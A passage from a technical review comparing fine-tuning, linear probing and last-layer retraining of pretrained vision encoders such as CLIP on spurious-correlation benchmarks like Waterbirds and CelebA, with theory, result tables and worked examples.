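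Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, the smallest singular value of $\Sigma$, is small if the shifted data barely vary in some direction. The cosine of the largest angle between the pretrained features and the unseen directions is $c$, and the theorem requires $c > 0$. The mismatch between the starting head $v_0$ and the correct head $v_\star$ is $\varphi$, defined by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. This mismatch is usually large because people start the head at random or at zero.

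With perfect features ($\epsilon = 0$), the right-hand side is positive, so fine-tuning always makes some error on shifted data, while the probe makes none under a similar condition on the angles. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the features approach perfection, the probe's error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. With poor features, the bracket turns negative and the bound is uninformative. On data from the training distribution, fine-tuning has lower error than the probe whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training data exactly.

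To test the role of feature quality, the experiment was repeated with MoCo-v1, an older encoder about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then beat the linear probe on the shifted Living-17 images, 71% to 66%.

### Probing first and fine-tuning afterwards

In the theorem, the damage depends on how bad the initial head is, so a possible remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning would start at $v = 4$ and $B = (1,1)$, where the training error is already zero, so the weights stay at the correct $(4,4)$. Their proof covers only cases like this one, in which the features are perfect and fine-tuning changes nothing.

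In the experiments LP-FT did well even though the features were imperfect.

| Average accuracy | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

With CLIP encoders on Living-17, LP-FT recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy that fine-tuning lost relative to the linear probe. For the ViT-B/16, accuracy on the new kinds of animals was 87.6% with the probe, 81.5% with fine-tuning and 86.1% with LP-FT. For the ResNet-50, it was 78.6%, 67.3% and 77.0%, respectively.

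Other ways of protecting the features helped. With MoCo-v2 on Living-17, giving the head a learning rate ten times as high raised fine-tuning from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalizing distance from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%, compared with 82.6% for LP-FT.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) points out another reason why such methods work. Probing also makes the head's weights larger, which reduces how much the features change during fine-tuning. In the small example, raising the output by 1 requires a feature to move by 1 when $v = 1$, but only by a quarter when $v = 4$.

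*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) extends the theory to a simple nonlinear network whose parts are trained at different speeds, much like the faster head above. Both this method and the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights let a network with real pretraining learn a new feature while barely distorting the old ones. This weakens the case for freezing, because it suggests that an encoder can learn from a new task without losing its pretrained features.

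### Do real features move as the theory predicts?

In the linear model, features in unseen directions do not move at all, but in real networks they move substantially. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features of each Living-17 image moved during fine-tuning and found an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animals and 0.0167 for new kinds. The features of the new animals moved less, as the theory predicts, but still 89% as far. On the FMoW satellite images, the features of the shifted images moved further than those of the familiar ones, contrary to the theory.

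*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports a much larger reversal in networks that model atoms and molecules. Fine-tuning shifted the distribution of features by 3.75 for familiar test data and by 6.54 for unfamiliar data. This measure compares whole distributions, while Kumar and colleagues compared single examples, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is clearly not a general law that fine-tuning changes the features of familiar data and leaves those of unfamiliar data in place. The evidence better supports a looser version of the theory, that large changes to the features are risky and a good starting head keeps them small. On Living-17, LP-FT moved the features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. In the atomistic networks, a multi-task form of fine-tuning cut the shift for unfamiliar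 data from 6.54 to 1.97 and generalized better.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning does worse only because it runs for too long. They used the shifted data to choose the settings for both methods, including when to stop fine-tuning. The probe still did better, as the theory predicts, averaging 67.1% accuracy to fine-tuning's 61.3%.

### Rare groups and unseen inputs

The theory depends on some directions being missing from the training data. Waterbirds doesn't meet this condition because its training set contains all four groups, though in very unequal numbers.

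Suppose two numbers describe each image. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The label equals the first number. If every training bird were on its usual background, the only training inputs would be $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which lie on one line. A waterbird on land, $(1, -1)$, is perpendicular to that line, so it would be an unseen input as the theorem defines it.

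If the training set includes even one waterbird on land, the training inputs cover both directions, so only the weights $(1, 0)$, which ignore the background, fit every example. A probe on features that keep the two numbers separate will reach these weights if it trains for long enough without a weight penalty, and so will a fine-tuned network that fits the training data perfectly. Training just takes longer when such exceptions are rare. In this idealized setting, then, freezing the features makes no difference, because neither method ends up relying on the background.

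Real probes on CLIP still make many errors on Waterbirds' worst group, so the idealized setting leaves out whatever causes them. The theory gives no reason to expect a probe to ignore the background. Its good results for probes assume that the training data vary in more directions than there are features, which is enough to determine the right head. In the two-number example, this assumption fails if every training bird is on its usual background, because the data then vary in only one direction while there are two features. A probe that starts from zero then learns the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it relies on the background as much as on the bird, and its output for a waterbird on land is 0, a tie between the two classes.

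Real photographs always contain something unseen, because a 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 color values and 4,795 training images cannot span all the possible directions. This applies to a new photograph of a waterbird on water as well as to one of a waterbird on land. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land probably cover less of their group's variety than the 1,057 on water do, so distortion might hurt the rare group somewhat more, but the theorem does not measure this effect.

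Some tests of spurious correlations leave certain combinations out of the training data entirely. *SAGE* (2026), for example, uses a version of MetaShift whose training pictures show cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes. A dog on a sofa would be a new combination, so the distortion argument is more likely to apply.

### Does pretraining help with biased data?

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, turned this distinction into a theorem and an experiment. They consider logistic regression on training inputs that lie in a subspace $W$. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

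$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The training data alone determine $w^*$. Training does not change the second term, which is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs. Pretraining, which supplies the starting weights, can therefore affect predictions only for inputs outside $W$.

They altered ImageNet in several ways. In one version, each training image had a color tint that depended on its label, and the test images had tints unrelated to their labels. In another, the tints appeared only at test time. They fully fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, one of them CLIP's ViT-B/32, and compared them with networks trained from scratch that did equally well on images like those in training. Pretraining helped substantially when the tints were new at test time, but hardly at all when they had matched the labels in training. Starting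 CLIP from a linear probe or from its zero-shot classifier, the remedy that follows from the distortion theory, made no real difference, and the model still relied on a spurious attribute that predicted the label in training.

On CelebA, too, CLIP pretraining gave little benefit beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict. Changing the data worked better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started with photographs of women and added copies in which they changed blond hair to another color or the reverse, so that nothing else about a face predicted the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on only 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA.

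The study includes no frozen probes, so it can't show how they compare. It also seems to conflict with the large gains from better pretraining that Ghosal and colleagues found on Waterbirds. The two results are consistent if, as Ghosal and colleagues think, a good encoder generalizes better from the few training examples that break the spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept a similar explanation for language models and count it as a form of extrapolation.

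### Fine-tuning on a deliberate shortcut

Trivedi and colleagues tested the distortion theory on a spurious correlation. They joined each CIFAR-10 picture, which defines the label, to a handwritten digit, which is the spurious attribute. Birds, for instance, usually came with a 2. They trained a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 with the digit matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of cases. The test pictures came from STL, once with matching digits and once with random ones. The table shows accuracy with random digits, with accuracy for matching digits in parentheses.

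| Training examples with the matching digit | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 (91.6) | 60.2 (98.1) | 84.2 (97.9) |
| 99% | 78.6 (93.9) | 36.3 (99.3) | 78.1 (94.8) |
| 100% | 77.0 (95.1) | 27.0 (97.9) | 75.5 (95.9) |

This is the clearest evidence that freezing can protect against a spurious correlation. Fine-tuning did far worse than the probe even when 5% of the training examples broke the pattern. The probe also used the digit, but randomizing the digit lowered the probe's score by 12 to 18 points, compared with 38 to 71 for fine-tuning.

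It is hard to say how much of this applies to CLIP on Waterbirds, where full fine-tuning with AdamW beat the probe. The digit experiment also takes its test images from a different source, so it combines the effect of a spurious correlation with that of unfamiliar images. And an encoder pretrained on photographs may represent handwritten digits less readily than lakes and forests. If so, a probe on the frozen encoder would have less information about the digit, while fine-tuning could teach the encoder to detect it. By contrast, CLIP's features already contain plenty of information about backgrounds.

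LP-FT did best at 95% but fell slightly behind the probe at 99% and 100%. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the first stage must avoid the easy shortcut, because limiting distortion isn't enough on its own. If the probe already fits the training data using the shortcut, little error remains to push the second stage towards better features. They made the probe's task harder in several ways, such as perturbing the features in the directions that most increase its uncertainty. Fine-tuning from these probes raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. In their tests on ordinary datasets, the features moved about as much as before, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from reduced distortion.

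Apart from the problem of unseen directions, fine-tuning can damage features when the core feature is noisy, even if every group is present. *Freeze then Train* (2022) varied the noise in the core feature on Waterbirds and CelebA and measured how much ERM training improved the network's features. To judge the features separately from ERM's classifier, it fitted a new last layer on balanced groups before and after training. Training helped less as the noise increased, and on Waterbirds high noise made the trained features worse than the original ones.

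## Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

A classifier may fail on waterbirds on land because its features describe the bird poorly, or because its last layer gives too much weight to the background even though the features describe the bird well. Both problems lower worst-group accuracy, so a low score doesn't show which one is responsible. One way to find out is to keep the features fixed and train a new last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. If the new classifier does well, the features already described the bird well enough to classify it.

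Balancing the groups means the background no longer predicts the type of bird. On the biased Waterbirds training set, a probe's first gradient step from zero weights includes the difference between the water and land features, multiplied by $0.95-0.05$. When each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, that factor becomes $0.5-0.5=0$.

The procedure works for both frozen and fine-tuned encoders, so researchers can use it to compare their features after removing most of the bias the classifier adds.

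### Deep Feature Reweighting step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They start with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and proceed as follows:

1. They fine-tune the whole network on the biased training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. They discard the last layer and run the validation images through the rest of the network, which gives 2,048 features per image.
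3. They keep every image from the smallest validation group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this makes 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. They standardize the features and fit a logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. They repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

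The new layer has only one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty. They choose it by fitting the layer on half of the validation set and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half.

On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered adjusted average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits weights to the labelled validation images, which most competing methods use only to choose settings.

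Without the $\ell_1$ penalty, the Waterbirds score was 87.7%, probably because 532 images are few for 2,048 features. Refitting the layer on a balanced part of the training set instead of validation images gave 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the network has already fitted the training images, so its features for the 56 waterbirds on land in that set differ from its features for new ones. A frozen encoder should not have this problem, since it has trained on neither set.

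### What a biased network knows about birds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks on the same birds against a plain gray background to check that the networks had learned to recognize birds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
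| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained with no birds on the wrong background classified birds on gray almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. But the network in the last row, which was trained without backgrounds, still scored only 75.2% on ordinary pictures, so a low worst-group accuracy does not always come from a learned shortcut.

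Much of this knowledge of birds comes from pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images. It reached 85.0% without pretraining on CelebA, which has about 163,000.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) used DFR to test whether training with group labels produces better features. Before retraining, GroupDRO with early stopping scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and ERM scored 68.9%. After the last layers of both networks were retrained on balanced groups, GroupDRO scored 89.9% and ERM 91.1%. GroupDRO's advantage therefore seems to come from a better last layer, the only part that a probe on a frozen encoder can change.

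After the last layer is retrained, the features still contain information about the background. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a last layer to predict whether the background was water or land, and on the features of one fine-tuned ResNet-50 it was at least 91% accurate in every group. DFR works because the new classifier gives the background features less weight.

### Fine-tuned and frozen features with a balanced classifier

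The highest Waterbirds score in that study, 97.2%, came from a ConvNeXt Large. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k (which other papers call ImageNet-21k), trained further on ordinary ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds with ERM. It scored 88.9% before its last layer was replaced.

Zhu and colleagues report DFR and GroupDRO for frozen CLIP encoders. The next table puts these beside the results for ImageNet encoders.

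| Encoder | Fine-tuned on the task? | Balancing method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | no | DFR | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | yes | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | no | DFR | 94.0 | – |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | yes | DFR | 94.3 | – |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | yes | DFR | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | no | DFR | 73.2 | 80.0 |
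| CLIP ResNet-50 | no | GroupDRO | 75.1 | 84.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | DFR | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 88.3 |

In a matched comparison of the ImageNet encoders, fine-tuning on biased images did not damage the features. It raised the ResNet-50's score by 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. It made almost no difference for the ConvNeXt on Waterbirds, which Izmailov and colleagues find unsurprising because ImageNet-22k has classes for many of the same bird species. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. On CelebA, fine-tuning improved the features of every model they tried.

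The table doesn't include both frozen and fine-tuned results for CLIP. On Waterbirds, CLIP's frozen ResNet-50 scores about 20 points below the fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50, which reaches 92.9%. Most of that gap is between the two frozen encoders, since the frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 scores 88.7%. On CelebA, CLIP's ResNet-50 is seven points ahead. This makes some sense, as ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and none for hair color.

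The classifiers also had different data. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted theirs to held-out validation images. Zhu and colleagues list DFR among the methods that use group labels in the training set, where a balanced sample of Waterbirds can have at most 224 images (4 × 56). They say they trained all models with SGD, and they don't mention an $\ell_1$ penalty.

A linear classifier can do better than the 73.2% for CLIP's ResNet-50 with the same features. Zhu and colleagues' method also ends in a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, and it reaches 86.8% when given the true groups, close to the 88.7% of the frozen ImageNet network. On CelebA it reaches 91.5%, more than DFR got from the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Retraining therefore gives a lower limit on how well a linear classifier can do with the features, and that limit can be far too low if the classifier is poorly fitted.

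With DFR, the fine-tuned CLIP transformers in *Change is Hard* score lower than the frozen ViT-L/14's 89.7%. But that paper's fine-tuning recipe worked unusually badly for CLIP, so the lower scores are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared freezing with full fine-tuning when neither method sees biased data. They fine-tuned all the weights of the ImageNet ResNet-50 on the balanced validation images alone. This gave 89.3% on Waterbirds, about the same as the frozen network's 88.7%, and 84.4% on CelebA, 11 points above the frozen network. So even without biased data, fine-tuning still helped where the encoder had learned little about the task in pretraining.

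### Contrastive adapters

Labelling the background of every image is expensive, so several methods try to infer the groups. Zhang and Ré use CLIP's zero-shot mistakes. When CLIP classifies most waterbirds correctly, the ones it misclassifies probably lie far from the rest in the embedding space and often belong to another group. Zhang and Ré train a contrastive adapter to bring these images closer to the rest of their class.

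For each class, they pick an image that zero-shot CLIP got wrong. They collect a set $P$ of images from the same class that CLIP got right, and a set $M$ of images from other classes whose embeddings are nearest to the chosen one. Let $z_u$ be the adapter's output for the chosen image, scaled to length one. The adapter then minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{z_u^\top z_p/\tau}}{e^{z_u^\top z_p/\tau}+\sum_{m\in M}e^{z_u^\top z_m/\tau}}.$$

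The loss falls when the misclassified waterbird moves towards the correctly classified ones and away from the landbirds that look most like it. A second loss keeps each image close to the text vector of its class. For this loss, Zhang and Ré repeat the images that zero-shot CLIP got wrong until they are as numerous as those it got right, which partly balances the groups.

With ViT-L/14, the contrastive adapter reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA, compared with 78.4% and 36.7% for an adapter trained with plain ERM. When trained on only 100 Waterbirds images, with just one in the smallest group, the contrastive adapter still scored 20.8 points above zero-shot classification.

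The gains depend on the data having a spurious correlation. On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, which have no obvious shortcut, the ERM adapter did better than the contrastive adapter with both encoders. On CIFAR-10.02 with ViT-L/14, for example, it scored 87.0%, compared with 82.2%. Zhang and Ré note that ERM adapters worked better when the groups were balanced.

Inferred groups don't help every method equally. Zhang and Ré also ran DFR with groups inferred from zero-shot errors. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it scored 51.9% when they balanced the groups by discarding images and 65.9%, the same as their plain ERM probe, when they repeated images instead.

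### Project, probe and aggregate

The group-balancing method of Zhu and colleagues, outlined earlier, has three steps. The first hides the class from a classifier so that its errors point to minority images. Let $x$ be the frozen embedding of an image and let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the text vectors of the class names. They multiply $x$ by

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z,$$

which removes the part of $x$ that lies along those text vectors. They then train a linear classifier with scores $W_b\Pi x$. During training they add $\ln\pi_y$ to the score of class $y$, where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the data, so that the classifier doesn't make its mistakes simply because waterbirds are rare.

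Their theory for this step uses linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the background when the regression can use all the features. After the projection, the weight is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}.$$

Here $r_s$ is the part of the background that the remaining features cannot predict, and $r_o$ is the corresponding part of what the removed features contributed to the label. In the previous section's example, the bird and the background are each coded as 1 or −1, and the bird alone determines the label. A regression on both gives the background zero weight. If the projection removes the bird completely and the background matches it in 95% of images, the background's weight becomes $0 + (0.95-0.05) = 0.9$, because the background is correlated with the missing bird.

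Each training image then gets an inferred group $\hat g$, which consists of its class and whether the biased classifier got it wrong. With two classes this makes four groups. A second linear classifier learns a weight vector $w_g$ for each group by minimizing

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,w_{\hat g}^\top x+\tau\ln\beta_{\hat g}}}{\sum_{g}e^{\,w_g^\top x+\tau\ln\beta_g}},$$

where $\beta_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction for group size. Finally, the weight vectors of each class's groups are added up:

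$$w_y=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)}w_g.$$

The result is an ordinary linear classifier with one weight vector per class.

The inferred groups are fairly good. With CLIP's ResNet-50, zero-shot classification misclassified 46% of the training waterbirds on land, and these made up 16% of its errors. The biased classifier misclassified 80% of them, and they made up 44% of its errors. The method also tolerates some mistakes in the inferred labels, since worst-group accuracy stayed high when Zhu and colleagues randomly reassigned up to 10% of them.

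They tested the contribution of each step with CLIP's ResNet-50:

| Steps used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred groups from the projection, no size correction | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Size correction, groups inferred without the projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Size correction with the true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the improvement comes from the correction for group size. Without it, the method scores 54.4%, below the 57% to 62% that is realistic for an ordinary ERM probe on this encoder. On CelebA, the projection also helps, adding 21 points. The inferred groups are accurate enough that the method scores within three points of what it achieves with the true groups on all three datasets.

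### Is the method optimal?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that their classifier minimizes the average error over equally weighted groups, but their proof contains a mistake. The best rule for that goal picks the class with the largest sum of $P(g\mid x)/\beta_g$ over its groups. These ratios are exponentials of the size-corrected scores, but the proof sums the scores themselves, which amounts to multiplying the ratios instead of adding them.

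The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the rescaled ratios for a picture are 0.6 for waterbird on land, 0.001 for waterbird on water, 0.38 for landbird on land and 0.019 for landbird on water. The sums are 0.601 for waterbirds and 0.399 for landbirds, so the best answer is "waterbird". The products are 0.0006 for waterbirds and 0.0072 for landbirds, so adding the scores gives "landbird".

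There is still good reason to expect the method to work. If each group's score is a bird part plus a background part, both classes' sums contain the same background parts. These cancel, leaving only the bird parts, so the two rules agree. Kirichenko and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where a picture's score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Whether this pattern holds for CLIP's frozen features is an open question.

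### How the methods compare

The recalibration method from You and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, also uses no group labels in training. It trains CLIP's projection layer with a contrastive loss that pulls image vectors towards the center of their class. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. For DFR with inferred groups, it shows the better of Zhang and Ré's two versions. All other DFR and recalibration figures come from Zhu and colleagues.

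| Method on frozen CLIP features | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, inferred groups | 63.9 (91.8) | 89.6 (91.8) | 65.9 (96.1) | 83.7 (91.2) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 (89.4) | 90.0 (90.7) | 86.9 (96.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |
| Recalibration | 76.9 (77.6) | 73.7 (81.1) | 88.2 (96.8) | 84.8 (87.8) |
| Project, probe and aggregate | 84.3 (88.3) | 91.1 (92.1) | 87.2 (94.6) | 90.4 (91.0) |
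| DFR, true groups | 73.2 (83.8) | 80.0 (92.8) | 89.7 (97.8) | 85.6 (90.8) |

With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the three specialized methods scored within 1.3 points of one another and not far below DFR with true groups. With this encoder, Zhu and colleagues' method had a clear lead only on CelebA. With the ResNet-50 on CelebA, DFR scored almost ten points higher with inferred groups than with true ones. True group labels can hardly be less informative than inferred ones, so the two papers must have fitted DFR differently.

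All of these methods still use group-labelled validation images to choose settings. Zhu and colleagues also tuned $\tau$ this way. Fixing it at 1 instead of 1.2 lowered the ResNet-50's Waterbirds score from 84.3% to 82.7% but raised the average from 88.3% to 91.3%.

A more flexible classifier did not help. Zhu and colleagues replaced their linear layer with a two-layer network on the same ResNet-50 features and got a Waterbirds score of 83.4%. Full fine-tuning with this loss gave about the same result, so using a linear classifier doesn't seem to limit the method.

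### Where retraining the last layer falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases have a colored patch stuck to the skin nearby, and no malignant case does. They pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions to create examples of this missing group for validation and testing.

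| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group where ERM did worst. Worst-group accuracy usually means each model's accuracy on its own worst group. For DFR that group is benign lesions without a patch, so the improvement is from 64.4% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

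The ERM column also makes it less clear how much the patch contributed to the errors. If the network had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto malignant cases should have lowered accuracy on them, but the two malignant groups score about the same. The training set has 7.5 benign cases for every malignant one, so ERM may simply have called too many lesions benign, and DFR may have helped mostly by balancing the classes. Or the network may not have recognized the pasted patches as patches.

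Le and colleagues then looked at individual features. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. A linear classifier can only change the weight of such a feature, so it can't use the lesion and ignore the patch unless other features help it tell them apart. The evidence for this switch comes from heat maps of a few examples, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

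When features mix the bird with the background, a linear classifier can fail even if the features fully determine the bird type. In an extreme case, an encoder outputs only the two features $ab$ and $a$, where $b=\pm1$ codes the bird (with $+1$ for waterbirds) and $a=\pm1$ codes the background. The bird type can be recovered exactly, because $ab\cdot a=b$. But waterbirds lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and landbirds at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and no straight line separates these pairs. Every linear classifier therefore gets at least one group wrong, even when trained on balanced groups. So a low score after retraining shows that the linear classifier could not separate the classes well, but the features may still contain the bird type.

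Kirichenko and colleagues also saw limited gains when they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures whose objects had been moved onto random backgrounds. Among pictures that showed an object on a background from another class, the share that the network assigned to the background's class fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%.

Reliance on texture was even harder to correct. On images where shape and texture suggest different objects, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures raised that share to 34.0%, but a network with all its weights trained on those images reached 81.4%.

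They also trained small networks from random weights on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, the networks barely learned to represent the vehicles. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups then gave about the same accuracy as retraining it on a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. Pretraining can prevent this failure because the encoder may already represent the core feature before any training on the biased data.

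Zhang and Ré note that no classifier trained on a frozen encoder can use information that the embeddings lack. They expect this limit to matter most when the new images differ greatly from those in pretraining, and the encoder itself may then need further training.

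## Why a linear probe relies on the background

On the same frozen ViT-L/14 features, an ordinary ERM probe reaches 65.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while a classifier retrained on balanced groups reaches 89.7%. So the features allow a much better linear classifier than the one ERM finds. This is odd because in the earlier example, with one number for the bird and one for the background, a single waterbird on land was enough to make a fully trained probe ignore the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the same puzzle, using the example of cows on grass and camels on sand.

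The two-number example leaves out two properties of real features. Some directions in feature space vary much more than others, and hundreds of directions carry little information about either the bird or the background but still help a classifier fit individual training images. In an analysis published in September 2026, Holstege and colleagues show how these properties together can make a probe rely on the background.

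### The max-margin classifier

Suppose that at least one linear classifier gets every training image right, so that the data are linearly separable. There are then infinitely many such classifiers, and the training method determines which one we get. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and centered features $x_i$, the margin of image $i$ is $y_i w^\top x_i$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so without a penalty the weights grow forever and only their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier,

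$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

As its weight penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression approaches the classifier with the smallest weights among all those that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

Adding images to a group changes this classifier only if they differ from the images already there. A thousand copies of a photograph impose the same condition as one copy, and so does multiplying the photograph's loss by a thousand.

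### Why directions of large variance are cheap

Holstege and colleagues rewrite the quantity $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to show which features it favors. Take the perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$. Now rescale every direction to unit variance and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight in these new coordinates. On the original scale this weight is $v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so

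$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The number $v_k$ measures how strongly a direction typically moves the classifier's score. A direction with 25 times the variance needs one twenty-fifth of the squared weight to have the same effect on the score. A background that varies more than the bird therefore needs less weight, which biases the classifier toward using it. A weight penalty causes this bias, as described earlier, but the max-margin classifier has it even without a penalty.

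The argument doesn't apply to fully converged logistic regression with no penalty on data that aren't separable, because its predictions stay the same however we rescale the features. Variance matters when the probe can fit the training set perfectly, has a penalty, or stops training early. Most of the CLIP probes described so far have a penalty or stop early.

### A worked example

Give each training image three kinds of features. The core feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background feature is 5 for water and −5 for land. Each image also has its own noise direction, perpendicular to everything else, along which its features have length 20. The noise is long, but it is useless for classifying any other image. (These sizes follow a simulation by Holstege and colleagues. Nobody has measured them on CLIP.)

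Suppose that on a majority image, such as a waterbird on water, the core feature contributes a share $c$ of the required margin of 1 and the background contributes the remaining $1-c$. The core weight is then $c$, which adds $c^2$ to the weight penalty. The background weight is $(1-c)/5$, which adds $0.04(1-c)^2$.

On a minority image the background counts against the right answer, so core and background together give $c-(1-c)=2c-1$. The noise has to add the missing $2(1-c)$. Since it has length 20, this takes a weight of $(1-c)/10$, which costs $0.01(1-c)^2$ for each minority image. With $m$ of them, the total cost is

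$$c^2+(1-c)^2\,(0.04+0.01m),$$

and it is lowest at $c=K/(1+K)$, where $K=0.04+0.01m$.

| Minority images in training | Core share $c$ | Background share | Score of a new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.61 |
| 56 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 240 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The stored noise adds nothing to a new minority image's score, which is therefore $2c-1$. If the score is negative, the classifier gets the image wrong. With 56 minority images in the training set, the classifier fits every training image but misclassifies new minority images, even though the core feature alone would classify everything correctly. With 100, it classifies new minority images correctly, but their score is barely above zero.

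The example lets the classifier use noise only for minority images, but this restriction hardly matters. If the classifier can also use the noise in majority images, then with 1,000 images, 56 of them in the minority, the core contributes 0.36 and the background 0.56, so the classifier still misclassifies new minority images. With equal numbers of majority and minority images, this version gives the background a weight of exactly zero.

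If the background's scale were 1 instead of 5, $K$ would be $1+0.01m$ and the core would always supply more than half of the margin.

That reassurance depends on the core feature being a single clean number, though. Nagarajan and colleagues looked at random features of handwritten digits and found that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of training images. Let $r$ be the size of the core-feature weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. With a background coded as 1 or −1, they prove that its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

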